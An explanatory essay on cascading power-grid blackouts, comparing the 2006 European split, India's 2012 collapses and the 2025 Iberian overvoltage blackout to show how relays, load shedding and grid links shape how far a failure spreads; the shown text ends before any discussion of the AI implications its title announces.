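# Cascading blackouts in interconnected power grids, and what they imply for networked AI

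## How an interconnected grid works, and what inventory and footprint mean

A cascading blackout is a loss of electricity supply that spreads through a power grid because each failure raises the chance of the next. Most power cuts stay small, such as when a car hits a pole or a work crew cuts a cable and a few streets lose power. A cascade can start from a fault not much bigger. On 14 August 2003, failing power lines in Ohio set off a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

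Nothing in or near those lines could have done damage on that scale by itself. Much of safety engineering developed around industrial accidents such as an explosion in a chemical store, which can release no more than the store holds. A blackout is different because a tripped line can cut power to a region even though the line itself holds almost nothing.

### Hazard inventory and footprint

Nuclear safety engineers write the limit on a store as a formula. DOE, the U.S. Department of Energy, publishes a handbook for estimating how much radioactive material an accident could put into the air at a site without a reactor. The estimate, which engineers call the source term, is a product of five quantities:

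Source term = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

The material-at-risk (MAR) is the amount of radioactive material the accident could affect. The other four are fractions. The damage ratio (DR) is the share of that material the accident does affect, and the airborne release fraction (ARF) is the share of the affected material that gets into the air. The respirable fraction (RF) is the share of the airborne material fine enough to inhale, and the leakpath factor (LPF) is the share that escapes past walls and filters. Suppose a room holds 1,000 grams and a fire affects 400 of them. If 1 percent of that becomes airborne, half of the airborne material is respirable, and a tenth of the respirable material gets through the filters, the release is 0.2 grams. If every fraction were 1, its worst value, the release would be 1,000 grams, the maximum possible.

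US chemical regulation uses a similar ceiling. Operators of plants that hold dangerous substances must estimate how far their worst release would reach. In *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated*, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency says that operators don't have to add together the contents of two tanks separated by a closed valve. They count the largest quantity in a single vessel or pipe and leave out whatever might drain from connected equipment. This is an accounting rule, and valves do fail, but even with the valve open the ceiling rises only to the contents of the two tanks. The EPA also accepts that a smaller tank may be the worst case, since it can do harm farther away if it is hotter, under more pressure or nearer the site boundary.

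The obvious way to lower such a ceiling is to store less. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued for this in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". As Dennis Hendershot recounts in CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Kletz asked whether plants needed their large quantities of flammable and toxic material. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England had prompted the question. Flavell-While reports in *Trevor Kletz* that Kletz thought the explosion was so devastating because an inefficient process required the plant to keep a large stock of hazardous chemicals. The gas leak at Bhopal in India ten years later fitted the argument even better, because the substance that escaped was an intermediate that the plant could have used as fast as it made it. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*,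 the worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, whereas the tank held a hundred tons.

An accident can also be much smaller than the maximum possible. According to official figures, the warehouse that blew up in the port of Beirut in August 2020 held about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. *Beirut explosion* (2021) estimates the strength of the blast from the growth of the fireball, and concludes that much less than the official quantity detonated.

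**Hazard inventory** is the stock of harmful material or energy at a site, which limits how much damage an accident there can do. **Footprint** is the people, area or systems that a failure reaches, regardless of how badly it harms each of them. A toxic leak may reach one town and kill thousands of people there, while a blackout may reach fifty million people and leave most of them with only a night without light and some spoiled food. A chemical plant's inventory largely determines its footprint, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about a power line's footprint from its inventory.

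Calling a blackout's footprint "unbounded" therefore means that nothing at the point of failure limits it. The physical layout of the grid still gives it an outer edge. The North American grid consists of three **interconnections**, also known as synchronous areas. In each one, alternating-current lines join the generators, so that all of them turn in step at one frequency. One interconnection covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada, one the western third, and one most of Texas. The 2003 blackout began in the eastern interconnection and did not spread to the other two. The Task Force put the loss at about 10 percent of the eastern interconnection's load. Load is the demand that a grid or a line is serving, in megawatts (MW). The size of the interconnection was thus a ceiling of the Beirut kind, but the blackout stopped far below it, so size alone does not explain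 how severe the blackout was.

### Balance, frequency and flow

Power stations generate at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance lines, which lose less energy as heat at higher voltages. Other transformers lower it again near customers. The Task Force gave two reasons why running such a system is hard. The first is that nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Batteries have eased this constraint since 2004 but have not removed it.

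The frequency of the alternating current shows at every moment how well supply matches demand. It is normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, rising when generation exceeds demand and falling when generation is short. *Why has it happened again?*, a lecture by Bialek, a power engineer at the University of Edinburgh, describes what happens when a large power station suddenly drops out. The missing energy comes first from the motion of all the other generators in the interconnection, which are heavy spinning machines. As they give up energy they slow down, which lowers the frequency. Governors on the turbines respond to the lower speed by admitting more steam or water, which raises output and stops the decline. This happens automatically, and because frequency is the same throughout an interconnection, generators a thousand kilometres away take part. Large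 deviations in frequency are dangerous to the machines because the changing speed causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

Voltage is more local than frequency. It depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that builds and releases the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers. Heavily loaded lines consume a lot of reactive power and can carry it only short distances. A region can therefore have voltage problems while frequency stays normal across the interconnection. Voltage begins to collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low, and it breaks through insulation and causes arcs if it rises too high.

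The Task Force's second reason is that an operator cannot steer alternating current as a valve steers water without control devices that were too expensive for general use. Power divides among all the paths that connect generators to customers, in inverse proportion to the impedance (roughly, the resistance to alternating current) of each. If two parallel lines carry 800 MW between them and the second has three times the impedance of the first, the first carries 600 MW and the second 200 MW. If the first line trips, the second immediately carries all 800 MW. If the second line was built to carry only 500 MW, it is now overloaded, even though it was working properly.

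A real network has hundreds of paths, so a sale between two countries also loads lines in countries that had no part in it. Bialek shows how power sold from northern France to Italy spreads over neighbouring grids, and how on one day in July 1999 the Belgian grid carried flows that no schedule explained. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, it is not unusual for physical flows in a dense network to differ significantly from the exchanges that traders have agreed. UCTE was the association of grid operators in continental Europe, whose networks supplied about 450 million people in 23 countries.

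Flows of this kind stop at the edge of an interconnection. Two interconnections are linked by an **asynchronous tie**, a direct-current connection that carries power without locking their frequencies together. Equipment at the ends sets the flow, so a shortage on one side does not automatically draw power from the other, and generators on the two sides cannot pull one another out of step. If one side collapses, the other's direct loss is the power the tie was carrying, which is a known number of megawatts. In this limited sense, it is like the contents of a tank.

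### Relays, the N-1 criterion, load shedding and islands

Current heats a line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, electricity jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. A **protective relay** is a device that disconnects a line or a machine when its measurements look like a fault. Without relays, a single short circuit could burn out equipment that takes months to replace. Disconnecting the equipment protects it but also pushes the flow elsewhere. A relay acts only on measurements at its own location, so in the two-line example, the second relay responds the same way even though its line is the last one left.

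Operators guard against this in advance with the **N-1 criterion**, which says that the loss of any single element must not trigger further failures. UCTE's version covers any probable single event that removes a generator, a line or a transformer, and requires the remaining elements to handle the changed flows and voltages. Some loss of supply is acceptable if it is predictable, confined to the operator's own area and compatible with secure operation elsewhere. The rule therefore limits the spread of failures rather than preventing them all. In practice, operators run lines below capacity so that each has room for the extra flow it would receive if a neighbouring line failed. In the two-line example above, where the second line is built for 500 MW, an operator following N-1 would not let the pair carry 800 MW.

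The guarantee covers one loss at a time. After a failure, operators must identify the worst failure that could come next and adjust the system to withstand it. North American policy in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to do this, and the rule does not cover a second failure within that time. The Task Force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be interdependent, and that planners should have foreseen them. Some areas therefore operate to "N-2", which allows for two losses together. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints the Task Force's chapter on the subject, gives two examples, densely populated cities and pairs of lines on a shared structure, where one lightning strike could disable both lines.

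Once prevention has failed, the remaining option is **load shedding**, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that supply and demand balance again. Relays do this automatically, one block of customers at a time, when the frequency falls too far. Operators can also order it by hand before then, but they have reason to hesitate. If blacking out a city district prevents a cascade, the residents will be angry and the operator will have no cascade to show that the decision was necessary. The Task Force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

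After a severe disturbance, groups of generators can fall out of step with one another, which engineers call **loss of synchronism**. Large power swings between the groups then trip the lines that connect them, and the grid separates into **islands**, each of which must balance its own supply and demand at its own frequency. An island that was importing heavily before the split is short of generation and must shed load quickly or go dark, while one that was exporting has too much generation and must shut some down.

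### Why utilities joined their grids, and how trade followed

A blackout can't spread to an isolated grid from its neighbours, so the case for connecting must be strong. Bialek writes that when each utility served its own customers from its own power stations, utilities connected to share reserves, control frequency better, and make limited, coordinated exchanges of power.

Interconnection reduces the reserves that utilities need. Two separate utilities whose largest generators each produce 1,000 MW must each keep 1,000 MW in reserve in case that generator fails. If adequate lines connect them, they need only 1,000 MW between them to cover the loss of one generator. Frequency also becomes steadier because more generators share each disturbance. Losing 1,000 MW removes a tenth of the output of a 10,000 MW system, but less than 0.4 percent of the 274,100 MW that UCTE estimated its members'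 area was generating on the evening of 4 November 2006. A larger interconnection is therefore safer on an ordinary day. The continental operators built theirs over some fifty years for mutual assistance, a principle they called solidarity.

The use of the network changed with the opening of electricity markets, which Bialek dates from 1991 and which let buyers look for the cheapest supply across borders. By 2003 cross-border trades amounted to 12 percent of load in Europe, and in the United States trade had grown fourfold since 1998. Wind power added long-distance flows that depended on the weather. In UCTE's description, the transmission network had turned from a tool for mutual assistance into a platform for shifting ever larger volumes of power across the continent, and its designers had planned for neither the trade nor the wind. New lines might have restored the margin, but many operators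 had great difficulty getting permission to build them, so they ran the existing network as close to its limits as the security rules allowed. Emergency help had to travel over the same lines as the trade, and lines already near their limits had little capacity left for it.

It is less clear how much markets are to blame for large blackouts. Bialek argued in 2003, and again after 2006, that the blackouts of those years were disasters waiting to happen, because operating procedures dated from the era when grids were run by self-sufficient monopolies. Each operator looked after its own area, and none could see the whole grid. UCTE agreed about the pressure from trade, but it also criticised regulators for not always supporting operators who asked for data from power stations and for powers to intervene. As an association of operators, UCTE had an interest in that explanation. The Task Force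 left the question open, and one of its 46 recommendations was an independent study of how restructuring and competition affect reliability.

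## Why Europe's 2006 cascade was contained and India's 2012 cascades were not

In November 2006 a heavily loaded line tripped in continental Europe, and in July 2012 another tripped in India. Neither interconnection could survive the loss of that line, so both already violated the N-1 criterion. Within seconds groups of generators lost synchronism and each grid broke into islands. The two grids had much the same defences on paper, but the outcomes differed. In Europe automatic load shedding stopped the fall in frequency. More than 15 million households lost supply, and operators restored every country to normal in less than two hours. In India the part of the grid that was short of power blacked out almost completely, and a day later the same happened over a larger area.

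### A line switched off for a ship

The events that led to the European cascade began in September 2006, when the Meyerwerft shipyard asked E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line over the river Ems so that a ship, the Norwegian Pearl, could pass on its way to the North Sea. E.ON Netz ran the transmission grid in that part of northern Germany and had done this several times before. It agreed to do so at 01:00 on 5 November and told the neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both calculated that their own grids would be heavily loaded but secure. To allow for the outage, the companies reduced the capacity available to traders between Germany and the Netherlands during those hours by 350 MW, and then by another 159 MW.

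At midday on 3 November the yard asked to move the switching three hours earlier, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed. The forecast data it sent to the other operators that evening did not include the change, and it did not tell RWE and TenneT until 19:00 on 4 November. By then traders held firm rights to the cross-border capacity for the new hours, so the companies could not repeat the reduction.

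UCTE gives two versions of what E.ON Netz checked on 3 November. In one, the company ran a new analysis and found no problem. In the other, its staff only made an estimate from experience. On the evening of 4 November, nobody at E.ON Netz calculated whether the grid could lose another line once the line over the Ems was open. RWE did run that calculation and found its own grid secure, but it left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid because no rule specified how far into a neighbour's network an operator had to look. Later simulations showed that, with the Ems line open, the loss of either of two other lines in the area would immediately have tripped the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf tie line between the two companies.

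E.ON Netz opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, and the flow on that tie line rose by more than 600 MW. The line's conductors could carry 2,000 amperes (A) continuously. RWE had set the relay at its end to trip at 2,100 A. E.ON Netz had set its own relay to trip at 3,000 A and allowed its dispatchers to run the line at up to 2,550 A for an hour. Either relay could take the line out of service, so RWE's lower setting was the actual limit. Dispatchers working from E.ON Netz's figures would have seen hundreds of amperes to spare when the line was close to tripping. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know RWE's setting. RWE replied that it had supplied the figure, most recently in September 2003, and had mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening, about twenty minutes before the trip.

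About half an hour passed between the opening of the Ems line and the trip, and E.ON Netz received warnings of high flows from the start. The European energy regulators' group, ERGEG, thought this was enough time to act. According to its report *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), E.ON Netz should have responded to the first alarms by having some power stations raise output and others lower it, or even by reconnecting the line over the river. UCTE put more weight on the operators' constraints. German operators had to try free measures, such as switching, before paying power stations to change their output, which took at least 15 minutes. But E.ON Netz did not think until 22:07 that it needed to act at all, so these constraints matter less than they seem to. Neither account is fully independent of the operators, since ERGEG also relied on their data without auditing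 it.

Between 22:02 and 22:10, the flow on the tie line rose by about 130 MW. Trading schedules change on the hour, and a shift of this size was ordinary. At 22:08, RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to connect two busbars (metal bars that join lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current on the tie line by about 80 A, but they did not run a calculation or consult RWE. Later simulations showed that it raised the current by 67 A. The line tripped at 2,120 A, two seconds after the busbars were connected.

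On those figures, the current would have stayed just below RWE's setting without the switching, at least for the moment. UCTE still did not call the decision to switch a cause, because the grid was already insecure. That seems right, since an ordinary change in trade had used up most of the remaining margin and another could have used up the rest.

### Three islands in Europe

The cascade ran south through Germany. A 220 kV line tripped two seconds after the tie line, and a 380 kV line tripped four seconds after that. More lines then failed in groups as each group took on the flow from the previous one. After fifteen seconds the generators on either side had lost synchronism, and relays opened lines in Austria, Croatia and Hungary as well. The interconnection, which had been generating about 274,100 MW, had split into three islands along boundaries nobody had planned.

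The western island stretched from Portugal to western Germany and included France and Italy. It had been generating 182,700 MW and importing 8,940 MW from the east. When the imports stopped, its frequency fell towards 49 Hz within eight seconds. Governors could add about 2,050 MW, less than a quarter of the lost imports.

The shortage then more than doubled as generators disconnected. Large power stations had to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, but wind farms and small combined heat and power plants usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. These smaller generators fed local networks, and their standards were written when there were too few of them to affect the whole grid. As frequency passed through 49.5 Hz, about 60 percent of the island's wind generation and 30 percent of its combined heat and power disconnected, as their settings required. UCTE counted 10,900 MW of lost generation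 in all, including only one large unit, of about 700 MW, in Spain.

Load shedding had to cover both losses. Relays and operators disconnected about 17,000 MW of customer load, nearly all of it automatically, and the operators' schemes also shut off 1,600 MW of pumps at pumped-storage plants. Frequency stopped falling eleven seconds after the split. The share of load cut ranged from 3 percent in the Netherlands to 19 percent in Portugal, because each country had its own thresholds, some relays measured frequency less accurately than others, and frequency levelled off so close to the first threshold of 49 Hz that some relays never acted. Switzerland was still building its scheme. The defence worked even though it was neither uniform nor complete, because enough relays in enough countries cut load as their owners had promised.

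Operators then started 16,800 MW of generation, out of a declared reserve of about 18,500 MW, and frequency was close to 50 Hz again by about 22:25. It might have recovered sooner if some local network companies had not begun reconnecting customers while frequency was still low, without asking the transmission operators whether the grid could supply them.

The north-eastern island, which included Poland, the Czech Republic and the windy north-east of Germany, suddenly had over 10,000 MW more generation than it could use, about 17 percent of its output. Frequency peaked at 51.4 Hz. The sensitivity of the wind farms helped here at first, because about 6,200 MW of them disconnected and brought frequency down to 50.3 Hz. A few minutes later they began to reconnect automatically, and the operators could not stop them. Polish and Czech power stations cut their output to compensate, so power flowed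 east out of Germany and loaded some lines and transformers to 120–140 percent of their limits. UCTE judged that a further split was a real danger. The third island, in the south-east, was short by only about 770 MW. Its frequency fell to about 49.7 Hz, which was not low enough to trigger load shedding, and nobody there lost supply because of the split.

Rejoining islands is hard because their frequencies must nearly match before anyone closes a line between them. From 22:34 German dispatchers tried seven times, and each time the line tripped again, in several cases because the frequencies still differed by about 0.3 Hz. At 22:47 a shorter line held. The south-eastern island rejoined two minutes later, which completed the reconnection 38 minutes after the split, by UCTE's count. Most of the operators learned only the next day that the grid had split into three. They had worked largely on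 their own. Working this way had allowed the cascade to start, but UCTE defended it for the reconnection, arguing that the time spent agreeing on a joint plan could have let the overloaded north-eastern island break up.

### One circuit between western and northern India

India had five regional grids in 2012. The Northern, Western, Eastern and North-Eastern grids formed one interconnection with a demand of 75,000 to 80,000 MW. The Southern grid connected to it only through asynchronous ties. At the end of July the monsoon had failed and demand in the north was high, while rain in the west had lowered demand there. Power therefore flowed from west to north, partly by a direct route and partly by a long one through the east.

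The direct route between west and north was very weak because a single 400 kV circuit was the only main alternating-current link still in service. According to the Enquiry Committee (2012) appointed by India's power ministry, one of the two circuits of the main line from Bina through Gwalior to Agra was out for an upgrade, and faults had taken out other lines nearby. The committee lists 48 lines that were out of service before the first collapse. Operators had switched off well over half of them because lightly loaded lines push voltage up and the grid lacked the equipment to hold it down in other ways.

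Several northern states were also **overdrawing**, or taking more power than scheduled. The Indian tariff charged or paid a utility for departing from its schedule, at a rate that depended on the frequency. Regulators had designed the charge to stop utilities from dragging frequency down, and it had done that well. But when frequency was close to 50 Hz, the rate was so low that a utility could ignore its schedule at little cost. The charge also did not depend on which line carried the extra power. Frequency was 49.68 Hz just before the first collapse, so the price did not reflect the state of the circuit at Gwalior.

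According to the grid operators' *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012), at 02:30 on 30 July Uttar Pradesh was taking over 850 MW more than scheduled, Haryana 518 MW more and Punjab 325 MW more. In the west, Madhya Pradesh, Gujarat and Maharashtra were together taking almost 2,200 MW less than scheduled, which left more power to flow north. The Sipat power station added to the surplus by producing about 400 MW above schedule. The regional control centre asked the station's operators to cut output, but they refused because one unit was in trial operation and due to enter commercial service within days.

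Control-room staff knew that the circuit was in danger. They told the northern states to shed load and the western states to reduce generation, and the Enquiry Committee concluded from recordings of their calls that they had tried desperately. Several states logged load shedding, but the flow on the circuit hardly changed. The law allowed only small penalties for disobeying such instructions, and some utilities had not paid the penalties they already owed. The national control centre lowered the official limit on transfers between regions for planned outages but not for unplanned ones. It explained that the limit was for day-ahead trading, that setting a new one needed elaborate study, and that regulations barred it from charging for congestion after an unplanned outage. The Committee found no such bar in the regulations, but it did find a similar restriction in a procedure that the control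 centre had written and the regulator had approved.

In Germany, one control room had also warned another, and a trading deadline had been an obstacle to reducing the flow. But E.ON Netz could have decided on its own to relieve its line, whereas the Indian control centres depended on states that gained from disobeying them.

At 02:33 on 30 July the Bina-Gwalior circuit tripped while carrying about 1,450 MW, although there was no fault. High current and low voltage had together entered the range of zone 3, a backup setting meant for distant short circuits. The current was within the conductors' rating, so the line could have kept carrying it. The line had two sets of protection, and on both days of the disturbance only one operated. The more sensitive of two relays determined when the line went out of service, as had happened on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf.

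### The collapse of the Northern grid

The power that had used the direct route now had to go round through the east. That path was so long that the link between western and northern generators was too weak to hold them in step. The Enquiry Committee illustrated this with a simplified model of two machines joined by a short tie carrying 800 MW and a long one carrying 400 MW. When the short tie trips, the machines are fully out of phase after about 2.3 seconds. The Committee warned that the model was too simple to reproduce the real event, but the grids separated about as fast. Relays had opened the last of the main alternating-current links into the Northern grid less than four seconds after the trip at Bina.

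The Northern grid was serving about 38,000 MW of demand. The Enquiry Committee put its lost imports at about 5,800 MW, or 15 percent of that demand. The operators' *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* puts the initial loss at no more than 4,367 MW, or 11 percent, because 1,400 MW had been arriving over direct-current links that did not depend on synchronism. The shortage was similar in scale to Western Europe's, which had lost about 10 percent of its supply by the time the small generators had disconnected.

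The Northern grid's load-shedding schemes gave almost no relief in practice, although on paper they were the stronger of the two. One set of relays was designed to cut off about 4,000 MW in three stages as frequency fell, which nearly matched the operators' estimate of the loss. A second set, which responded to how fast frequency was falling, was designed to cut off about 6,000 MW. Together they covered more than a quarter of the region's demand. Yet within about six and a half seconds of separating from the rest of the grid, the Northern grid was below 47.5 Hz and its power stations had begun to disconnect to protect themselves. Only a few pockets kept power, including one of about 250 MW around the Badarpur power station in Delhi.

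The governors did not respond either. India's grid code had required them for years, but generating companies objected that frequency varied too widely and that a governor would cut output whenever a low frequency began to recover. By 2010 the regulator had narrowed the permitted frequency range and changed the rule to meet the second objection. The Enquiry Committee still found no evidence of governor action on either day. It concluded that the authorities had never taken breaches of the code's security provisions seriously and had focused only on overdrawing.

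This explanation is plausible, and incentives may have made matters worse. A working load-shedding relay cuts off its owner's customers, partly for the benefit of other states, while a broken one does its owner no harm until the grid collapses. European operators faced similar incentives, but enough of their relays worked.

It is less certain that load shedding would have saved the Northern grid. The Enquiry Committee thought it could have, but reported only 17 days after the first collapse and said that firm answers would need a detailed simulation of all four regions. Power swings inside the Northern grid were also tripping lines while frequency fell, and cutting off customers does not by itself stop a swing. The Committee's findings, which put much of the blame on states and generators, also call for some care because the heads of the two national grid companies assisted the Committee.

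### The same trip a day later

Operators restored the Northern grid by 16:00 on 30 July, but much the same lines were still out of service the next day. At about 12:50 that day, a 250 MW generating unit at Suratgarh in Rajasthan stopped. Possibly as a result, the flows on two smaller lines between west and north rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level, and both lines tripped. This left the main circuit as almost the only link between the two regions. At 13:00 the same relay setting as the day before tripped that circuit, again without a fault. The Enquiry Committee records that the circuit was carrying less power than the day before, but at a lower voltage, which was enough to bring the relay into its tripping range.

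Power again rerouted through the east, and the generators fell out of step. This time the point of greatest strain was just inside the Eastern grid, near its border with the Western grid, so the lines there opened first. The Western grid separated along with a small part of the Eastern grid. The Northern, Eastern and North-Eastern grids stayed connected as one island, with generation about 3,000 MW short of demand.

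The shortage was only about 6 percent of the island's demand, roughly half the proportion that had brought down the Northern grid. On paper, the relays could shed nearly four times the shortage, about 5,600 MW based on how far the frequency fell and another 6,020 MW based on how fast it fell. Again they shed too little. The frequency settled near 48.1 Hz for about a minute, and the Committee thought that working governors might have brought it back up in that time. Then, possibly after another generator tripped, large swings began, and lines and power stations disconnected across all three regions. The collapse cut off about 48,000 MW of load, roughly two-thirds of what the interconnection had been serving.

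On 30 July the split ran along the Eastern grid's northern border, and the Eastern grid survived with the west. On 31 July it was producing slightly more power than it used, but it went dark because the split had left it attached to the north, which was short of power. Little about its own defences can have changed overnight, so the different outcome came from where the split fell.

### How the Western and Southern grids survived

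The Western grid survived because it was exporting power when the grids split. No border protected it, since it had been synchronized with the others until then. On 30 July the island that contained it had about 5,800 MW of surplus generation. Frequency rose to 50.92 Hz, then settled at 50.6 Hz after about 3,340 MW of generation disconnected. On 31 July the Western grid was almost alone in its island, and frequency reached 51.4 Hz. It settled near 51 Hz after about 2,000 MW was lost from a handful of units.

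A surplus of generation is easier to correct than a shortage. Disconnecting a few large power stations can remove thousands of megawatts, and their owners have good reason to maintain the protection that does this. Removing that much demand requires relays to work at many points in networks owned by many utilities. The Enquiry Committee took the sharp rise in frequency as a sign that western governors were not working either. The Western grid's survival is therefore weak evidence that its defences were sound, and the troubles of Europe's north-eastern island show that a surplus can still be dangerous.

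The Southern grid stayed up on 31 July. Its asynchronous ties kept its generators out of the swings to the north, but it had been importing about 2,000 MW over a direct-current line from Talcher, in the Eastern grid, and lost that power when the east collapsed. Its frequency fell from 50.06 to 48.88 Hz. A controller on another direct-current link raised the Western grid's supply from 880 to 1,100 MW, and load-shedding relays cut off about 984 MW of customers. A special protection scheme at the southern end of the Talcher line should also have helped but did not operate.

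The table below compares four islands whose power shortages were large enough to need load shedding. It leaves out Europe's south-eastern island, whose shortage was too small to trigger any.

| Island | Power lost, as a share of demand | Frequency | Load shedding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 4 November 2006 | about 10% | levelled off near 49.0 Hz | about 17,000 MW cut off | survived |
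| Northern India, 30 July 2012 | 11 to 15% | below 47.5 Hz within seconds | about 10,000 MW planned, little delivered | collapsed |
| Northern, Eastern and North-Eastern India, 31 July 2012 | about 6% | near 48.1 Hz for a minute, then collapse | about 11,600 MW planned, too little delivered | collapsed |
| Southern India, 31 July 2012 | about 7% | fell to 48.9 Hz | about 984 MW cut off | survived |

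Of the four islands, the two that survived both had load shedding that worked well enough. Neither the size of the shortage nor the size of the island explains which ones survived. The three Indian regions that fell together on 31 July had lost a smaller share of their power than either survivor, and the survivors were the largest and smallest of the four islands. Four islands are too few to prove a rule, and there were other differences. European operators had thousands of megawatts of idle generation they could start, while northern India had been unable to meet 8.5 percent of its peak demand that July. But such reserves take minutes to start, and the Northern grid was lost within seconds.

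Working load shedding may be what separates these cases, but the edges of the European interconnection give some evidence that the type of link between grids also matters. On the evening that a switching error in northern Germany split the grid, direct-current cables were carrying about 2,200 MW to Scandinavia and 1,990 MW from France to England, and neither flow was interrupted. Two of the Scandinavian cables increased their exports slightly to relieve the surplus in the north-eastern island. Spain's link to Morocco used alternating current and tripped when frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. Morocco, which had been importing 490 MW, drew power from Algeria and Tunisia until its link to Algeria tripped as well. According to UCTE, Morocco then shed 300 to 350 MW of load and Tunisia 31 MW.

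Direct-current borders also limit how much power a region can lose at once. The trip at Bina removed a circuit carrying 1,450 MW, under 4 percent of the Northern grid's demand. The loss grew to several times that because the remaining alternating-current links took up the flow, the generators fell out of step, and relays opened those links too. Direct-current links in their place would probably have kept carrying the same power as before. The Northern grid would still have needed governors or load shedding to cover the missing 1,450 MW, and its performance on those two days suggests it might have failed to cover even that. If it had failed, the Eastern grid would have lost only its exports to the Northern grid.

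## Equipment that disconnects itself: the Iberian blackout of 2025 and data centres

In western Europe in 2006, wind farms and small power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which worsened the power shortage, and load shedding compensated for the loss. On 28 April 2025, high voltage set off a similar reaction in Spain, but no defence stopped it. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining generators, until their relays disconnected them too. Mainland Spain and Portugal, with nearly 60 million people, lost all power. Overloaded lines had spread the European failure of 2006, but in Spain many lines were carrying too little power.

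ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first overvoltage blackout on the European system. Such blackouts may not stay unusual, since another ENTSO-E panel concluded in April 2026 that overvoltage had also caused one in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

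### How losing a generator can raise the voltage

A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its production depends on its voltage and hardly changes with the load, while its consumption grows with the square of the current. A busy line therefore consumes more than it produces, which lowers the voltage, while a nearly idle line raises it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that this rise in voltage is to be expected on sunny days, when solar panels on local networks supply nearby customers and leave the transmission lines with little to carry.

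Other equipment has to absorb the surplus reactive power. Shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid, do this in fixed steps. Generators can adjust the amount smoothly, and those in voltage-control mode absorb more as the voltage rises. Most wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor instead, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

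Suppose such a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar and the voltage rises. If it trips, it absorbs none. The lines that were carrying its power are also less loaded, so they consume less reactive power, which raises the voltage further.

One generator that trips on high voltage does the grid little harm, but it is dangerous when many generators have similar settings and the voltage is already near them. Spain's rules allowed the 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which is at or just above Spain's operating limit.

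### From oscillations to collapse

The morning of 28 April was typical for spring, with strong sun in the south-west and exports of up to 5,000 MW. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the system was N-1 secure according to the operators' calculations. The German grid in 2006 and the Indian grid in 2012 were not. But the N-1 criterion covers only the loss of a single element, and that day the relays of many separate power plants acted within seconds of one another.

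Conventional power stations were supposed to hold the voltage steady, but one in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's first findings, reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, used another unit overnight but judged on the morning of the 28th that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Some of the stations that were running failed to deliver the reactive power that the rules required. They had to match the operator's reference values at least 75 percent of the time, but the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and they faced no financial consequence for falling short.

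Just after noon the grid began to oscillate. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the panel's factual report of October 2025, describes two episodes. From 12:03 to 12:08 power, voltage and frequency swung 0.63 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal. From 12:19 to 12:22 a slower swing, at 0.21 times a second, occurred between the western, central and eastern parts of the continental interconnection. Operators damped both by following an agreed protocol. They reduced exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and held the direct-current link to France at constant power.

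These measures raised the voltage because the Spanish lines then carried less power. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

At 12:32:00 the voltage was still below 420 kV. Over the next 57 seconds, before the larger losses began, wind and solar generators producing 208 MW disconnected, and the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW, perhaps because rooftop solar panels had tripped. Local network companies could not see the output of such small units in real time.

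| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, taking 355 MW of wind and solar generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency |
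| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The voltage on the public grid at Granada was only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped, within even Portugal's limit. The relay measured voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the private 220 kV network that collected power from the plants. High voltage in that network therefore disconnected generators while the public grid was within its normal range.

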